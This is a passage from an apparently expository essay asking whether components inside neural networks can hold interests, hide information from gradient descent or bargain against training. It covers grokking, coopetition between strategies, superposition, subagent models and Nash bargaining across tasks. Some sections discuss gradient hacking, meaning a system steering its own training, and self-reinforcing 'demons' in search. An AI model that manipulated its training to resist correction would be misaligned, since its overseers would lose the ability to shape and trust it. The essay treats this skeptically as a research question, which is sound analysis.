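Varma and colleagues reasoned that a memorizing circuit must grow with every new example while a generalizing circuit need not, so below some critical dataset size, memorizing should need a smaller norm for the same score. They tested this on small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. As the dataset grew, the norm needed for the same score increased in networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorize, but not in networks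 that had learned the general rule.

The theory also predicted a reversal that nobody had reported. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the examples until they answered every test question correctly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other examples fell almost to zero. As the theory had predicted, changing the strength of the weight decay did not change this size. They also expected that a network trained on close to this number of examples might end with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, at least 6 settled at middling accuracy, including one at 83 per cent.

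In the reversal, the generalizing circuit was fully formed and still correct on every remaining example. Gradient descent weakened it anyway, because memorizing those examples now took smaller weights. Varma and colleagues did not look for signs that a circuit worked to preserve itself, so this is weak evidence that circuits lack interests. It does show that a theory that attributes no interests to circuits can predict which one will dominate and when it will be replaced.

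Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory relies on weight decay, although grokking also occurs without it. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. Newer measurements fit parts of their account. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 configurations and found that doubling the data made them generalize about four times sooner, while doubling the width made them generalize only about 1.2 times sooner. The norm of the weights fell steadily during the transition.

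Other recent work questions whether grokking always involves competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduced the delayed, sudden improvement in a linear network that could not memorize its data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers follow identical reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and concluded that grokking fits memorized facts into circuits that already exist. If some cases of grokking involve only one mechanism, those cases contain no competing mechanisms that could bargain. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that accuracy on new examples can drop substantially again long after grokking, so even where circuits do compete, the generalizing circuit may not stay dominant.

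### Two strategies that share parts

A component can also help another that it competes with. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The network could solve the task by finding the matching character and copying its label, which is a form of in-context learning. It could also recall the third character's label from its weights and pick that label from the two shown.

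To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in test sequences. A network that matches characters will give the swapped label, and a network that recalls will give the one it saw in training. The network moved from matching to recall between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and both strategies were present during that period.

The change happened almost entirely in the first layer. At first, its attention heads (components that move information between positions in a sequence) carried information from each character to the label beside it. Later, these heads made each position attend mostly to itself. The heads in the second layer copied a label to the output under both strategies and hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing too.

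They then tested whether recall had helped matching develop. When they gave each class a new random label in every sequence, so that only matching could work, a new network made little progress for a long time. A network given fixed second-layer weights from one that had already settled on recall learned quickly. In a stricter version, the second-layer weights came from a network trained only on data where matching was useless. Matching developed with weights taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into that run, but not with earlier or later ones.

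Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction in a small mathematical model. Its loss has three ingredients, the error of each strategy and a penalty for using both. If each strategy has a single strength, a for matching and d for recall, and the shared parts are already correct, the loss becomes

((1 − a)² + 0.1)(1 − d)² + 0.1a²d²

The loss is 0.1 with matching alone (a = 1, d = 0), 0 with recall alone (a = 0, d = 1), and 0.1 with both at full strength. Matching develops first in the simulation because recall is represented by a longer list of numbers, which takes more time to learn. Once matching is strong, gradient descent can still lower the loss by raising d. The penalty then pushes a back down, and matching fades.

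If the first 0.1 were 0, matching alone would also reach zero loss, and the strategy that developed first would remain. To try this in real networks, Singh and colleagues made the matching character identical to the third character, where before it had been a different drawing from the same class. This made matching more reliable, and the network kept matching. The same change worked in a twelve-layer transformer.

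These experiments altered the training data and froze parts of the network to see what would develop, so they did not test whether a finished component steers. But they make it harder to say which parts would be bargaining. The network used the second-layer heads for matching and then for recall with little change, so they can't belong to a faction with an interest in one strategy winning.

Three papers also found that learning speed, initial weights and data can determine the result. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a race between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, with a sharp switch from one result to the other as the task changes. Slowing only the generalizing circuit's learning moved the switch point. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a three-layer transformer could build the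 same mechanism in three ways, and its initial weights determined which one it used. The boundaries between outcomes were sharp except where two of the possible circuits shared a part. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) proves that the loss never rises during an idealized phase of competition among attention heads.

### Features that lose their gradient

Competition can also leave a network worse at its job. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where common features of the data slow down the learning of rarer ones. (A feature here is a property of the input that helps to predict the answer.)

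The gradients that backpropagation calculates explain the effect. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score z, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ). As z increases, the loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + eᶻ) per unit of score, which is 0.5 when z is 0 and about 0.018 when z is 4. If the network learns one feature quickly and uses it to raise z from 0 to 4, any second feature in the same example then receives a gradient about 28 times smaller, however useful it might be elsewhere. The gradient shrinks because the example has little error left to correct, not because the first feature acts on the second.

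*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. The network used both axes at first, but when the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight decay, other standard remedies for overfitting and a different optimizer did not make it use the vertical axis.

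Researchers still disagree about the details. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the 2020 paper did not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training, but reports a similar effect in images, where learning broad, smooth patterns hinders learning of fine detail. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks and find that features from overrepresented groups of examples still have a large influence after training. They conclude that a preference for wide margins between classes, a common explanation for shortcut learning, is not its only major cause.

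A starved feature is not the result of a bargaining failure, because no component blocked a change that would have lowered the training loss. The loss was already close to zero without that feature. An engineer could still reasonably call the result a failure, since the feature might have helped on new kinds of data.

### How features divide limited space

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied networks with more features to represent than neurons to represent them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron, and features whose arrows overlap interfere with one another. If Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i, its capacity is

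Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature whose arrow is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature with no arrow has 0. Total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Three equal arrows spaced evenly around a circle have a capacity of 2/3 each, which uses up the two dimensions available.

Scherlis and colleagues then used a Lagrange multiplier, the same tool that produces shadow prices, to find which division of capacity gives the lowest loss. At the minimum, an extra unit of capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has part of a dimension. Features for which it would reduce the loss by more already have a whole dimension, and features for which it would reduce the loss by less have no capacity.

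They worked out the full solution for a network that predicts a weighted sum of squared features. For example, suppose there are four features and two neurons, with importances of 4, 2, 2 and 0.5. Suppose also that extreme values are fairly common, with a kurtosis of 5 (a normal distribution has 3). Their formulas then give this result:

| Importance | Capacity | Loss saved per extra unit of capacity |
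|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The two middle features share a neuron, and the expected loss is about 11.7. If the neuron represented only one of them, the loss would be 17. With a kurtosis of 3 or less, sharing never lowers the loss, and the two neurons would represent the two most important features.

The calculation describes the minimum of the loss, which training doesn't always reach. Scherlis and colleagues found that its predictions also matched the behaviour of trained two-layer networks with several other activation functions. Applying the idea to larger networks is harder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that the methods for recovering features can create patterns that researchers might mistake for the network's allocation.

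### Allocation or selection

A defender of the planner view can read all of this as allocation. Gradient descent gives norm to whichever circuit uses it more efficiently, and space to whichever features reduce the loss most. On this view, circuits and features don't negotiate for these resources, just as computers and paper don't negotiate for shares of a company's budget. Gradient starvation and the influence of starting weights show that the allocation can be short-sighted, but even a short-sighted allocation doesn't require agreement between the parts.

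Describing the process as a game doesn't change this, because a theorist chooses the players and their strategies. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models useful features and misleading shortcuts as rival strategies played by the training examples, and assumes that the network's neurons divide into two separate groups. Schuurmans, Zinkevich and Balduzzi also chose the players and strategies in the games they built from network units.

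A defender of the bargaining view can accept all these findings and reply that allocation by results is a kind of selection. Natural selection has no aims, but it produced animals that do. People still seek out sugar when it harms their health, because the craving helped their ancestors survive. Gradient descent might similarly strengthen a component that pursues a goal because pursuing it lowered the training loss, so knowing why a component grew is not enough to tell what it does afterwards.

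The analogy is weak because natural selection can only keep or discard an animal's genes, while gradient descent adjusts the inside of each component directly. If a component's goal raises the loss on a training example, the gradient will usually push against the goal. A goal could survive more easily if it never conflicted with the loss during training. For example, if v was always above 0.3 and c always below 0.2 in the training data, every trade was worth making, so a component that sought trades would do as well as one that sought v − c. The difference would appear only when someone used the network with a higher cost, such as 0.9.

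But a bad trade at that point would not prove that A had an interest, because a component that had merely learned to send "yes" every time would make the same mistake. The engineer would still have to damage the connection and see whether A found another way to get the trade through. The studies of circuits, strategies and features measured accuracy, weights and the development of mechanisms, and did not include such a test. They support the planner's account of how components grow, but do not show whether any component has learned to steer.

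### A network as a group of agents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, try to describe a network's subagents mathematically. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next token in a text. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that outcome, so an agent is better off when outcomes it considers likely occur.

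A group of agents forms a composite by logarithmic pooling. The composite raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to 1. Many real networks produce probabilities in a similar way. Their final layer adds up scores and then exponentiates them, so adding two contributions to the scores multiplies the corresponding probabilities. A member benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own.

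For example, suppose that John and David both give pepperoni a probability of 0.9, while John gives mushroom 0.08 and anchovy 0.02 and David gives the reverse. With equal weights, the composite gives pepperoni about 0.918 and the others about 0.041 each. John's expected welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360, and so does David's. The composite gives each man's second choice less probability than he does, but it gives more to the topping that both like best.

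Lee and colleagues prove that combining agents' probabilities by multiplying them can benefit every member of a group only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, a member can gain only if another loses, and sometimes all of them lose. For example, if one agent gives heads a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, the equal-weight composite gives it about 0.786, which raises the first agent's welfare by 0.075 and lowers the second's by 0.250. If the probabilities are averaged instead of multiplied, no member can gain without another losing, however many outcomes there are.

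Further theorems show that if a composite benefits all its members, any distribution close enough to it also divides into members who all benefit. But some sets of agents can't form such a group, whatever their weights. An agent that benefits from joining a group may also contain subagents that are worse off for it.

Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be divided into any number of different subagents, which limits what the framework can show about real networks. A network that gives heads a probability of 0.5 could consist of one agent that gives it 0.8 and another that gives it 0.2, or of agents that give it 0.99 and 0.01. The network's output is the same in both cases, so the existence of a division is no evidence that the network contains those subagents. The committee theorem for incomplete preferences has the same limitation.

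The definition of welfare also lets a system have preferences merely by assigning probabilities. A weather model that gives rain a probability of 0.9 would count as preferring rain, although it does nothing to bring rain about. Lee and colleagues justify the definition by noting that training maximizes the logarithm of the probability a network gives to its data. But they calculate welfare using the agents' own probabilities, not the data. In the example with two outcomes, suppose the coin is fair. Joining the composite raises the first agent's welfare, but the prediction of heads moves from 0.6 to 0.786, and the average loss on real tosses rises from 0.714 to 0.891. The framework therefore allows agents to have interests that conflict with the loss, but it assigns those interests by definition.

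Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a language model to adopt a kind persona (Luigi) can make a hostile one (Waluigi) easier to bring out. Suppose a composite gives a weight of 0.25 to an agent that favours heads, 0.25 to one that equally favours tails, and 0.5 to a neutral one. If training raises the heads agent's weight to 0.35 but keeps the composite's probability of heads at 0.5, the tails agent's weight must also rise to 0.35. They prove a general version of this for small changes, provided that other agents on the favoured side don't lose weight instead. They also prove that bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the kind one alone, for the same small change in behaviour. This proof requires that the hostile persona add a new way to adjust the model that is connected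 to those outcomes.

These are theorems about distributions, and Lee and colleagues did not test them on a trained network. They call the analysis a theoretical baseline and note that its subagents need not correspond to any circuit or persona that a researcher could find. To test the analysis on a trained network, a researcher would have to identify components by other means, for instance by measuring what each attention head adds to the final scores. Because welfare is calculated only from probabilities, the researcher would then also have to change the conditions, as the engineer did with A and B, and see whether any component acted to restore an outcome even when that increased the loss.

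## Whether a component can hide anything from the optimizer

A component could not cause a bargaining problem just by having its own interests. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem also requires the buyer and seller to have private information that they can misreport. The training software can read every number inside a network, so none of them is secret. But a planner must also know the effects of those numbers, and a gradient describes only the effects of very small changes to the current weights, on the current batch of examples.

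### What a gradient leaves out

Suppose a network has two inputs and returns u times the first plus v times the second. In every training example both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2, so the loss is ½(u + v − 2)². The gradient is u + v − 2 for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount. If both start at 0, training ends with both at 1. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1, it ends with them at 1.1 and 0.9. Both networks fit the training data exactly, but for the inputs 2 and 0, the first returns 2 and the second returns 2.2.

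The difference between u and v is an accident of the starting weights, and the software could print it at any time. Neither the training data nor the weights contain evidence about which difference is right, so the software can't determine it, and neither could an informed planner with the same data. A gap in the training data becomes private information only if some component has access to the missing fact and behaves differently because of it.

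Plain gradient descent can leave a whole unit unchanged. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that when a unit's output and the derivative that backpropagation computes for it are both zero, every weight leading into or out of the unit has a gradient of zero. But the unit then contributes nothing to the network's output on the examples where both are zero, so it avoids training only while it has no effect.

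Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, leaves out more. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B would give 10, but the system chooses B once in a thousand tries. It then has a 61 per cent chance of never choosing B in 500 tries. Under the learning rule that Peshkin and colleagues studied, each reward for A makes A slightly more likely, so B becomes even rarer.

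Usually no component has the missing fact about B either, but a network may have learned about B from other data. For example, a language model might learn a problem-solving method from its training text and never use it during reinforcement learning. The rewards then contain no information about how well the method works, although the knowledge is somewhere in the weights. This is closer to private information than anything in the two-weight network, even if no component is withholding the method for its own benefit.

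The gradient also misses gains that need several weights to make a large move together. It predicts the effect of a joint change by adding up the predicted effects of changing each weight alone, so if two weights each have a slope of zero, it predicts no gain from moving both. The cooperating agents who stayed on the safe branch had nearly the same problem. This shortfall comes from a limit on calculation, since the components contain no information that the optimizer lacks.

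### Directions that training barely touches

In the two-weight network, raising both starting weights by 0.1 doesn't change the final weights, but raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 shifts the final weights by the same amounts. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured this effect for every direction in the weight space of a small real network. They differentiated through the whole of training to get the training Jacobian, a table of how much each final weight responds to a small change in each starting weight. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small changes along each of a set of independent directions. The two-weight network's singular values are 0 and 1.

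Their main network had 64 hidden units and 4,810 weights, and learned to recognize small images of handwritten digits until its training loss was close to zero. Its singular values fell into three regions without sharp boundaries:

| Region | Approximate number of directions | What training does to a small nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 500 | Magnifies it, in some directions by orders of magnitude |
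| Bulk | 3,000 | Carries it through almost unchanged |
| Stable | 750 | Partly cancels it |

Belrose and Scherlis shifted the starting weights along one bulk direction by amounts from 0.001 to 1,000, and the final weights moved by almost exactly the predicted amount across that whole range. Along the direction with the largest singular value, the prediction broke down at a shift somewhere between 0.1 and 1.

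They then changed the trained network's weights along each direction and compared its predictions before and after. Changes along bulk directions had almost no effect on predictions for new images of digits. For images of random noise, these changes had about as much effect as changes along the other directions, and for digits with inverted colours, their effect was no longer much weaker. The two-weight network is similar, since the difference between u and v matters only when its two inputs are unequal.

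The bulk depends on the inputs. Networks that started from different random weights had similar bulk directions, and so did a network trained on shuffled labels. A network trained on random noise had hardly any bulk directions. When Belrose and Scherlis restricted training to bulk directions, it made no progress until they included about 4,000 of them. Training worked with about 300 directions from the stable region.

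These were very small networks. Belrose and Scherlis also checked a network with 61,706 weights and again found most singular values very close to 1, but the calculation took hundreds of CPU-days and did not produce the directions, so they could not test how those directions affected behaviour. They also trained that network without regularization, which is extra pressure towards simple or small weights. Weight decay would probably erode the bulk. In the two-weight network, a penalty of 0.005(u² + v²) and steps of 0.1 would shrink the difference between u and v to about 37 per cent of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

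A component could therefore keep an accidental property throughout training if that property lay in the bulk. But the property would hardly change the loss on the training data, so it could not help the component influence training. A property that does change the loss has a gradient, so it is not hidden from the optimizer. This is the main reason to doubt that a component can benefit from hiding something from the optimizer during training. It is less reassuring about what happens after training, when people give the network unusual inputs.

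An optimizer can still make progress along a direction of low curvature, and such a direction can contain most of the remaining error. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also uses the word "bulk", but for every direction except the few in which the loss curves most sharply. After ordinary training, the loss stopped falling when training continued only along the sharpest directions, but fell as usual when it continued only along the rest. *BSFA* (2025) found that changing the step size in those flatter directions had a marked effect on training speed, while changing it in the sharp ones had little.

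In the chaotic region, a different kind of information is missing. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge. The loss rose along the straight line between their final weights, which suggests that the two networks had settled in different valleys. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and it was lower in wider networks and when the step size was increased more slowly at the start.

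An early gradient therefore contains almost no information about which valley training will end in. To choose a valley, a component would have to predict the rest of training more accurately than anyone can, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could.

### Ridges that steer the search

A search that uses only local information might still favour patterns that exploit this limitation. Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) illustrates this with a ball rolling down a hillside in many dimensions. A bump beside the ball's path hides a steep drop, so the ball rolls past it. Where two bumps push in different directions, the ball ends up following one of them, and that bump continues to affect its route. If bumps that steer the ball well tend to keep steering it, the ball will follow increasingly effective ones until it is in a narrow channel between high walls. Wentworth calls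 such a self-reinforcing pattern a demon, though it needs no intelligence.

His examples come from outside machine learning. Chemical systems tend towards lower free energy, and some early chemicals happened to raise or lower the barriers between states in ways that produced more of those chemicals. Companies seek profit, but their managers choose actions that look good, including changes to how the company evaluates managers. Managers already have private information and interests of their own, which a neural network would have to develop.

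The pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil tried to produce a demon with ordinary gradient descent in *Tessellating Hills* (2020). The loss was

L(x) = −x₀ + ε(x₁s₁(x) + x₂s₂(x) + … + x₁₆s₁₆(x))

The first term rewards increasing x₀ without limit. Each s is a wave pattern, a sum of five random waves that repeats every 2π along every coordinate. Because ε is 0.0025, the patterns are faint near the starting point, where every coordinate is zero. Each pattern is multiplied by its own coordinate. If pattern 7 has a ridge that diverts some of the movement along x₀ into x₇, then x₇ grows and strengthens pattern 7, which may divert the search further.

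The simulation ran for 5,000 steps of fixed length, each with a random jolt of about the same size. For the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily and the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns developed and several coordinates grew sharply. From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a valley and x₀ stopped rising.

The formula implies that progress along x₀ can stop at a valley floor only where the waves' slopes along x₀, each multiplied by its coordinate, add up to 1/ε, or 400. The sum cannot reach 400 while the other coordinates are near zero, so the trap lay far from the start. The waves themselves moved the search to a region where they were strong.

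Readers disagreed about whether this was anything more than a local optimum. A commenter reran the simulation with one wave pattern instead of 16, which left no other patterns to select among, and with ε forty times as large, and saw the same behaviour. DaemonicSigil found random seeds that did not trap the search and took them as a sign that selection mattered. The commenter answered that in one such case the ridges ran exactly at right angles to x₀, so they could not divert the search. On this account, the search catches on the first slanted ridge it meets. Another reader asked about 10,000 dimensions, where more ways out would make it harder to get stuck in local minima. A later rerun with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 steps seemed to be heading for a minimum but had not reached one.

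Wentworth answered a similar objection by arguing that how the search reaches a pit matters more than the pit itself. A search that falls into the first pit it meets has not compared it with others. If ridges compete and the search systematically follows the more effective ones, a second selection process is operating, with a different result from the first. He thought this requires a landscape in which a ridge that steers the search now will probably keep doing so, but he did not know how to quantify that requirement. Deciding between the two accounts of the simulation would require running it with many seeds and checking whether the winning pattern reinforced itself more than the patterns the search met earlier, but the discussion under the post contains only a few runs.

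DaemonicSigil conceded that the model was contrived and said little about how common demons are. The reviewer who summarized both posts for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, also thought the space needed "a fairly specific shape". A reader of the newsletter pointed out that researchers already study how small changes in starting conditions lead to different local minima. Another reader, commenting on Wentworth's post, noted that a search algorithm, unlike a living thing, can always go back to a saved copy or start again.

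Even if selection among ridges is real, a ridge is a feature of the loss function, which stays fixed while the weights move. Pattern 7 cannot misreport its strength. The simulation is good evidence that gradient descent can follow a self-reinforcing route to a poor result, but nothing in the simulation has information that the optimizer lacks.

### How long a harmful component can last

The argument against lasting resistance is that gradient descent adjusts every part of a component at once. Suppose the rest of a network already gives the correct answer of 2, and a component adds pqr to it, where p is the strength of its input connection, q an internal weight and r the strength of its output connection. All three start at 1, so the network returns 3 and the loss, ½(pqr)², is 0.5. The gradient for each weight is 1, so a step of 0.1 lowers all three to 0.9, and the component's contribution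 falls from 1 to 0.729. Two more steps bring it to about 0.51.

Gradient descent can change every part of a component, so the component has nowhere to keep a protected copy of itself. Apart from the running averages that many optimizers keep, each update depends only on the current gradient. Having lowered the loss a thousand steps ago therefore gives a component no advantage now, and it cannot secure a higher loss now in return for a lower one later. The update also does not depend on any damage that a larger change might cause. If a step makes the loss jump, later updates start to bring it back down. Parties to a bargain rely on protected assets, past service, promises and threats, and gradient descent gives components no way to use them.

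The argument is strongest for components that substantially affect the loss. In the example, the contribution roughly halves in three steps but takes about 1,150 steps to fall to 0.01, because the gradient for each weight shrinks as the other two weights and the error shrink. By then the component adds only 0.00005 to the loss. Where the loss is very flat, a component could remain for the whole training run. Optimizers that adjust for curvature would remove it sooner.

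The argument also assumes that the training data do not depend on what the network does. This is true when a language model learns from a fixed collection of text, but not in reinforcement learning, where the system's actions determine what it learns from. In principle, a system that understood its training could choose actions to influence how training changes it, which is called gradient hacking. Such a system would have private information in the full sense economists use, but it would first need aims of its own.

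### Why selfish genes can spread

In biology, a part can prosper while harming the whole. A sexually reproducing animal with two versions of a gene normally passes each to half its offspring, through a cell division called meiosis. Some genes bias meiosis in their own favour. Suppose one version reaches 90 per cent of a carrier's offspring but reduces the number of offspring by 20 per cent. While it is rare, it leaves 2 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.44, copies for every copy that an ordinary version leaves. It would spread even if it reduced the number of offspring by 40 per cent.

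The harm can be large and lasting. In *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive*, Bradshaw, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) studied stalk-eyed flies with an X chromosome that biases its own transmission. These flies were less able to make ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and compensated by eating more and burning more energy at rest. This is probably because harmful mutations have built up in large inverted stretches of the chromosome. These stretches seldom exchange material with a partner chromosome, so natural selection removes their mutations only weakly.

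*Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* (2021) lists three ways for a genetic element to increase its own transmission. It can reduce the transmission of its competitors, copy itself more often than the cell divides, or move towards the cells that will become eggs or sperm. All three depend on copying. In ordinary training there is one network, and each weight has one value, which the next step replaces, so a weight cannot produce more weights like it.

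Selfish genes also usually need sex and outbreeding to spread, because these carry them into lineages that did not have them before, according to *Selfish genetic elements* (2018). In an asexual lineage, a harmful element stays with the descendants of its first carrier. If it cuts offspring by 20 per cent each generation, then after ten generations that lineage is only about a tenth as large as a rival without it. *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* (2023) similarly describes cooperation as straightforward in asexual organisms because all their genes share one fate. The weights of a network trained on one loss also share one fate, because they have no sexual reproduction through which some could separate from the rest.

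The biological rule about outbreeding has exceptions. Some selfish elements pair a toxin with its antidote, so that offspring that don't inherit the element die. Biologists have recently found several of these in species that do not always outbreed, and *A toxin-antidote selfish element increases fitness of its host* (2023) notes that this challenges the older view. But these elements still spread by inheritance, which has no counterpart inside a single network.

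Evolution also differs from gradient descent in how it handles parts that must change together. Suppose two weights a and b are both 1 and the loss is (a + b − 4)² + 100(a − b)², which penalizes any mismatch. A mutation that raises a alone by 0.1 increases the loss from 4 to 4.61, so selection would reject it. The gradient is −4 for both weights, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0025 raises them together, and both pass 1.1 after 11 steps. A mutation that raises a alone by less than about 0.04 would lower the loss, and in general a simple search by mutation and selection follows the gradient on average when its mutations are small enough. Randomness is therefore the less important difference. If whole networks reproduced without exchanging parts, a harmful part would also stay tied to the networks that contained it.

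Ryan Kidd (2022), in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, compares training with the evolution of the peacock's tail. Once peahens prefer long tails, males with long tails have more offspring, and their sons inherit the tails while their daughters inherit the preference. Each trait then strengthens selection for the other until long tails reduce survival too much for the process to continue. Kidd concludes that this is not gradient hacking because no agent directs it, and he notes that gradient descent has no population in which a preference could spread. But he suspects that local search could produce runaway patterns without any agent, and he is unsure whether gradient descent gets trapped as badly as evolution did with the peacock. *Tessellating Hills* is more directly relevant to that suspicion than any example from genetics.

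Engineers can reintroduce copying. In Qi and colleagues' market of language-model agents, an instruction can spread because it makes the agent carrying it rich, whether or not it improves the market's answers as a whole. Companies also train new language models on text that older models wrote, so writing habits can pass from one model to the next. In both cases the copying happens between models or agents, outside the gradient calculation that adjusts each one's weights.

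## Training with more than one objective: tasks, stages and cooperating models

The argument that gradient descent acts as an informed planner assumes that a single loss determines how every weight changes. But engineers often train one network on several tasks, change the objective partway through training, or connect several models that are each trained on their own reward.

### Tasks that need the same weights

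Suppose a network with two weights has to label the objects in a photograph and estimate how far away they are. At the current weights, the gradient of the labelling loss is (10, 0) and the gradient of the distance loss is (−0.6, 0.8). These gradients conflict, because a small gradient descent step on either loss alone raises the other.

The simplest remedy is to add the losses and follow the gradient of the sum, (9.4, 0.8). The labelling gradient is ten times as long as the distance gradient, so it almost completely determines the direction. The table compares this rule with three others by the rate at which each loss falls per unit of distance moved, for a very small step.

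| Rule for choosing the step | Fall in labelling loss | Fall in distance loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add the losses | 9.96 | −0.53 (a rise) |
| Shortest mixture of the two gradients | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nash bargaining, equal weights | 4.47 | 0.45 |
| Nash bargaining, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 7.25 | 0.12 |

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduces the third rule, which treats the tasks as players bargaining over the next update. They may agree on any update up to a fixed length. If they fail to agree, the weights do not change. Each task's payoff is the fall in its own loss, which for a small update Δθ is gᵢ · Δθ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that task's loss.

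John Nash showed in the 1950s that only one solution to such a problem meets four conditions. No other agreement is better for one player without being worse for another. Swapping the players' names changes nothing. Adding options that the players would not choose leaves the agreement the same, and so does measuring one player's payoff in different units. The solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains. For the tasks, it gives

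Δθ = Σ αᵢgᵢ, where αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · Δθ)

A task that gains little from the update therefore gets a large weight. In the example, the weights are about 0.16 for labelling and 1.58 for distance, and each loss falls at 45 per cent of the fastest rate possible for that loss alone.

Navon and colleagues think the condition about units is the only one that isn't obviously natural for tasks, but they defend it as useful. If an engineer divided the labelling loss by ten, the sum rule would give a different step, while the Nash step would stay the same. With two tasks, the Nash rule scales both gradients to the same length and adds them.

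With either the sum rule or the Nash rule, no other small step of the same length would lower one loss faster without lowering the other more slowly. The rules differ in how they divide the gains, and the sum rule can raise one task's loss. The Nash rule in effect lets a task refuse such an update, which no part of a network can do in ordinary training. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the engineer wants. In this example the sum rule lowers the total loss about twice as fast, so an engineer whose goal is to lower the total has no reason to use the Nash rule.

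Navon and colleagues compared shared networks with networks trained separately on each task. When a shared network had to predict 11 properties of molecules, adding the losses made it perform 177.6 per cent worse on average than separate networks. The Nash rule cut this to 62.0 per cent. On indoor photographs with three tasks, the Nash rule did 4.0 per cent better than separate networks, while adding the losses did 5.6 per cent worse. On street scenes, the Nash rule came second to a rule that weights tasks by their uncertainty. A simulated robot trained on ten actions with the Nash rule succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for an ordinary shared network and 90 per cent for separate ones.

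Bargaining may not explain all of the improvement. On the molecules, a much simpler method that adds the logarithms of the losses scored 77.8 per cent, better than most of the more complex methods. This method ignores conflicts between gradients but is insensitive to the scale of each loss, so much of the benefit seems to come from preventing large losses from dominating. The Nash rule is also slow, because it needs a separate gradient for each task. Training the robot took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary shared network. Recalculating the tasks' weights only once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds, with 87 per cent success.

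The players in this game are the tasks, not the components of the network. One update changes all the shared weights, and the software calculates every task's payoff from its gradient, so private information plays no part in conflicts between tasks. The bargain always reaches the efficient frontier for that step. If tasks could misreport their gradients, the Nash rule would be easy to exploit. Suppose the distance task's gradient were reported as (−0.8, 0.6), which exaggerates the conflict. The rule would shift towards that task, and the distance loss would really fall at a rate of 0.57 instead of 0.45, while the rate for the labelling loss would drop from 4.47 to 3.16. Misreporting only the gradient's length would change nothing, because the rule ignores length.

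The guarantee is weaker over a whole training run. Navon and colleagues prove that all the losses converge and that the weights approach a point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so no small step helps every task. If every loss is convex, no task can improve from that point without another getting worse. Neural networks rarely have convex losses, so other weights may be better for every task.

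*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) extends the method to tasks of unequal importance, such as a main task and others that engineers add only to help with it. The last row of the table uses this version. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) treats components, rather than tasks, as the players. It applies the formula to experts, which are modules that each handle some of a network's inputs, and combines their parameters as if they were negotiating. A program still computes each expert's payoff and the agreement, so the experts don't conceal information or make offers.

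### When later training follows a different objective

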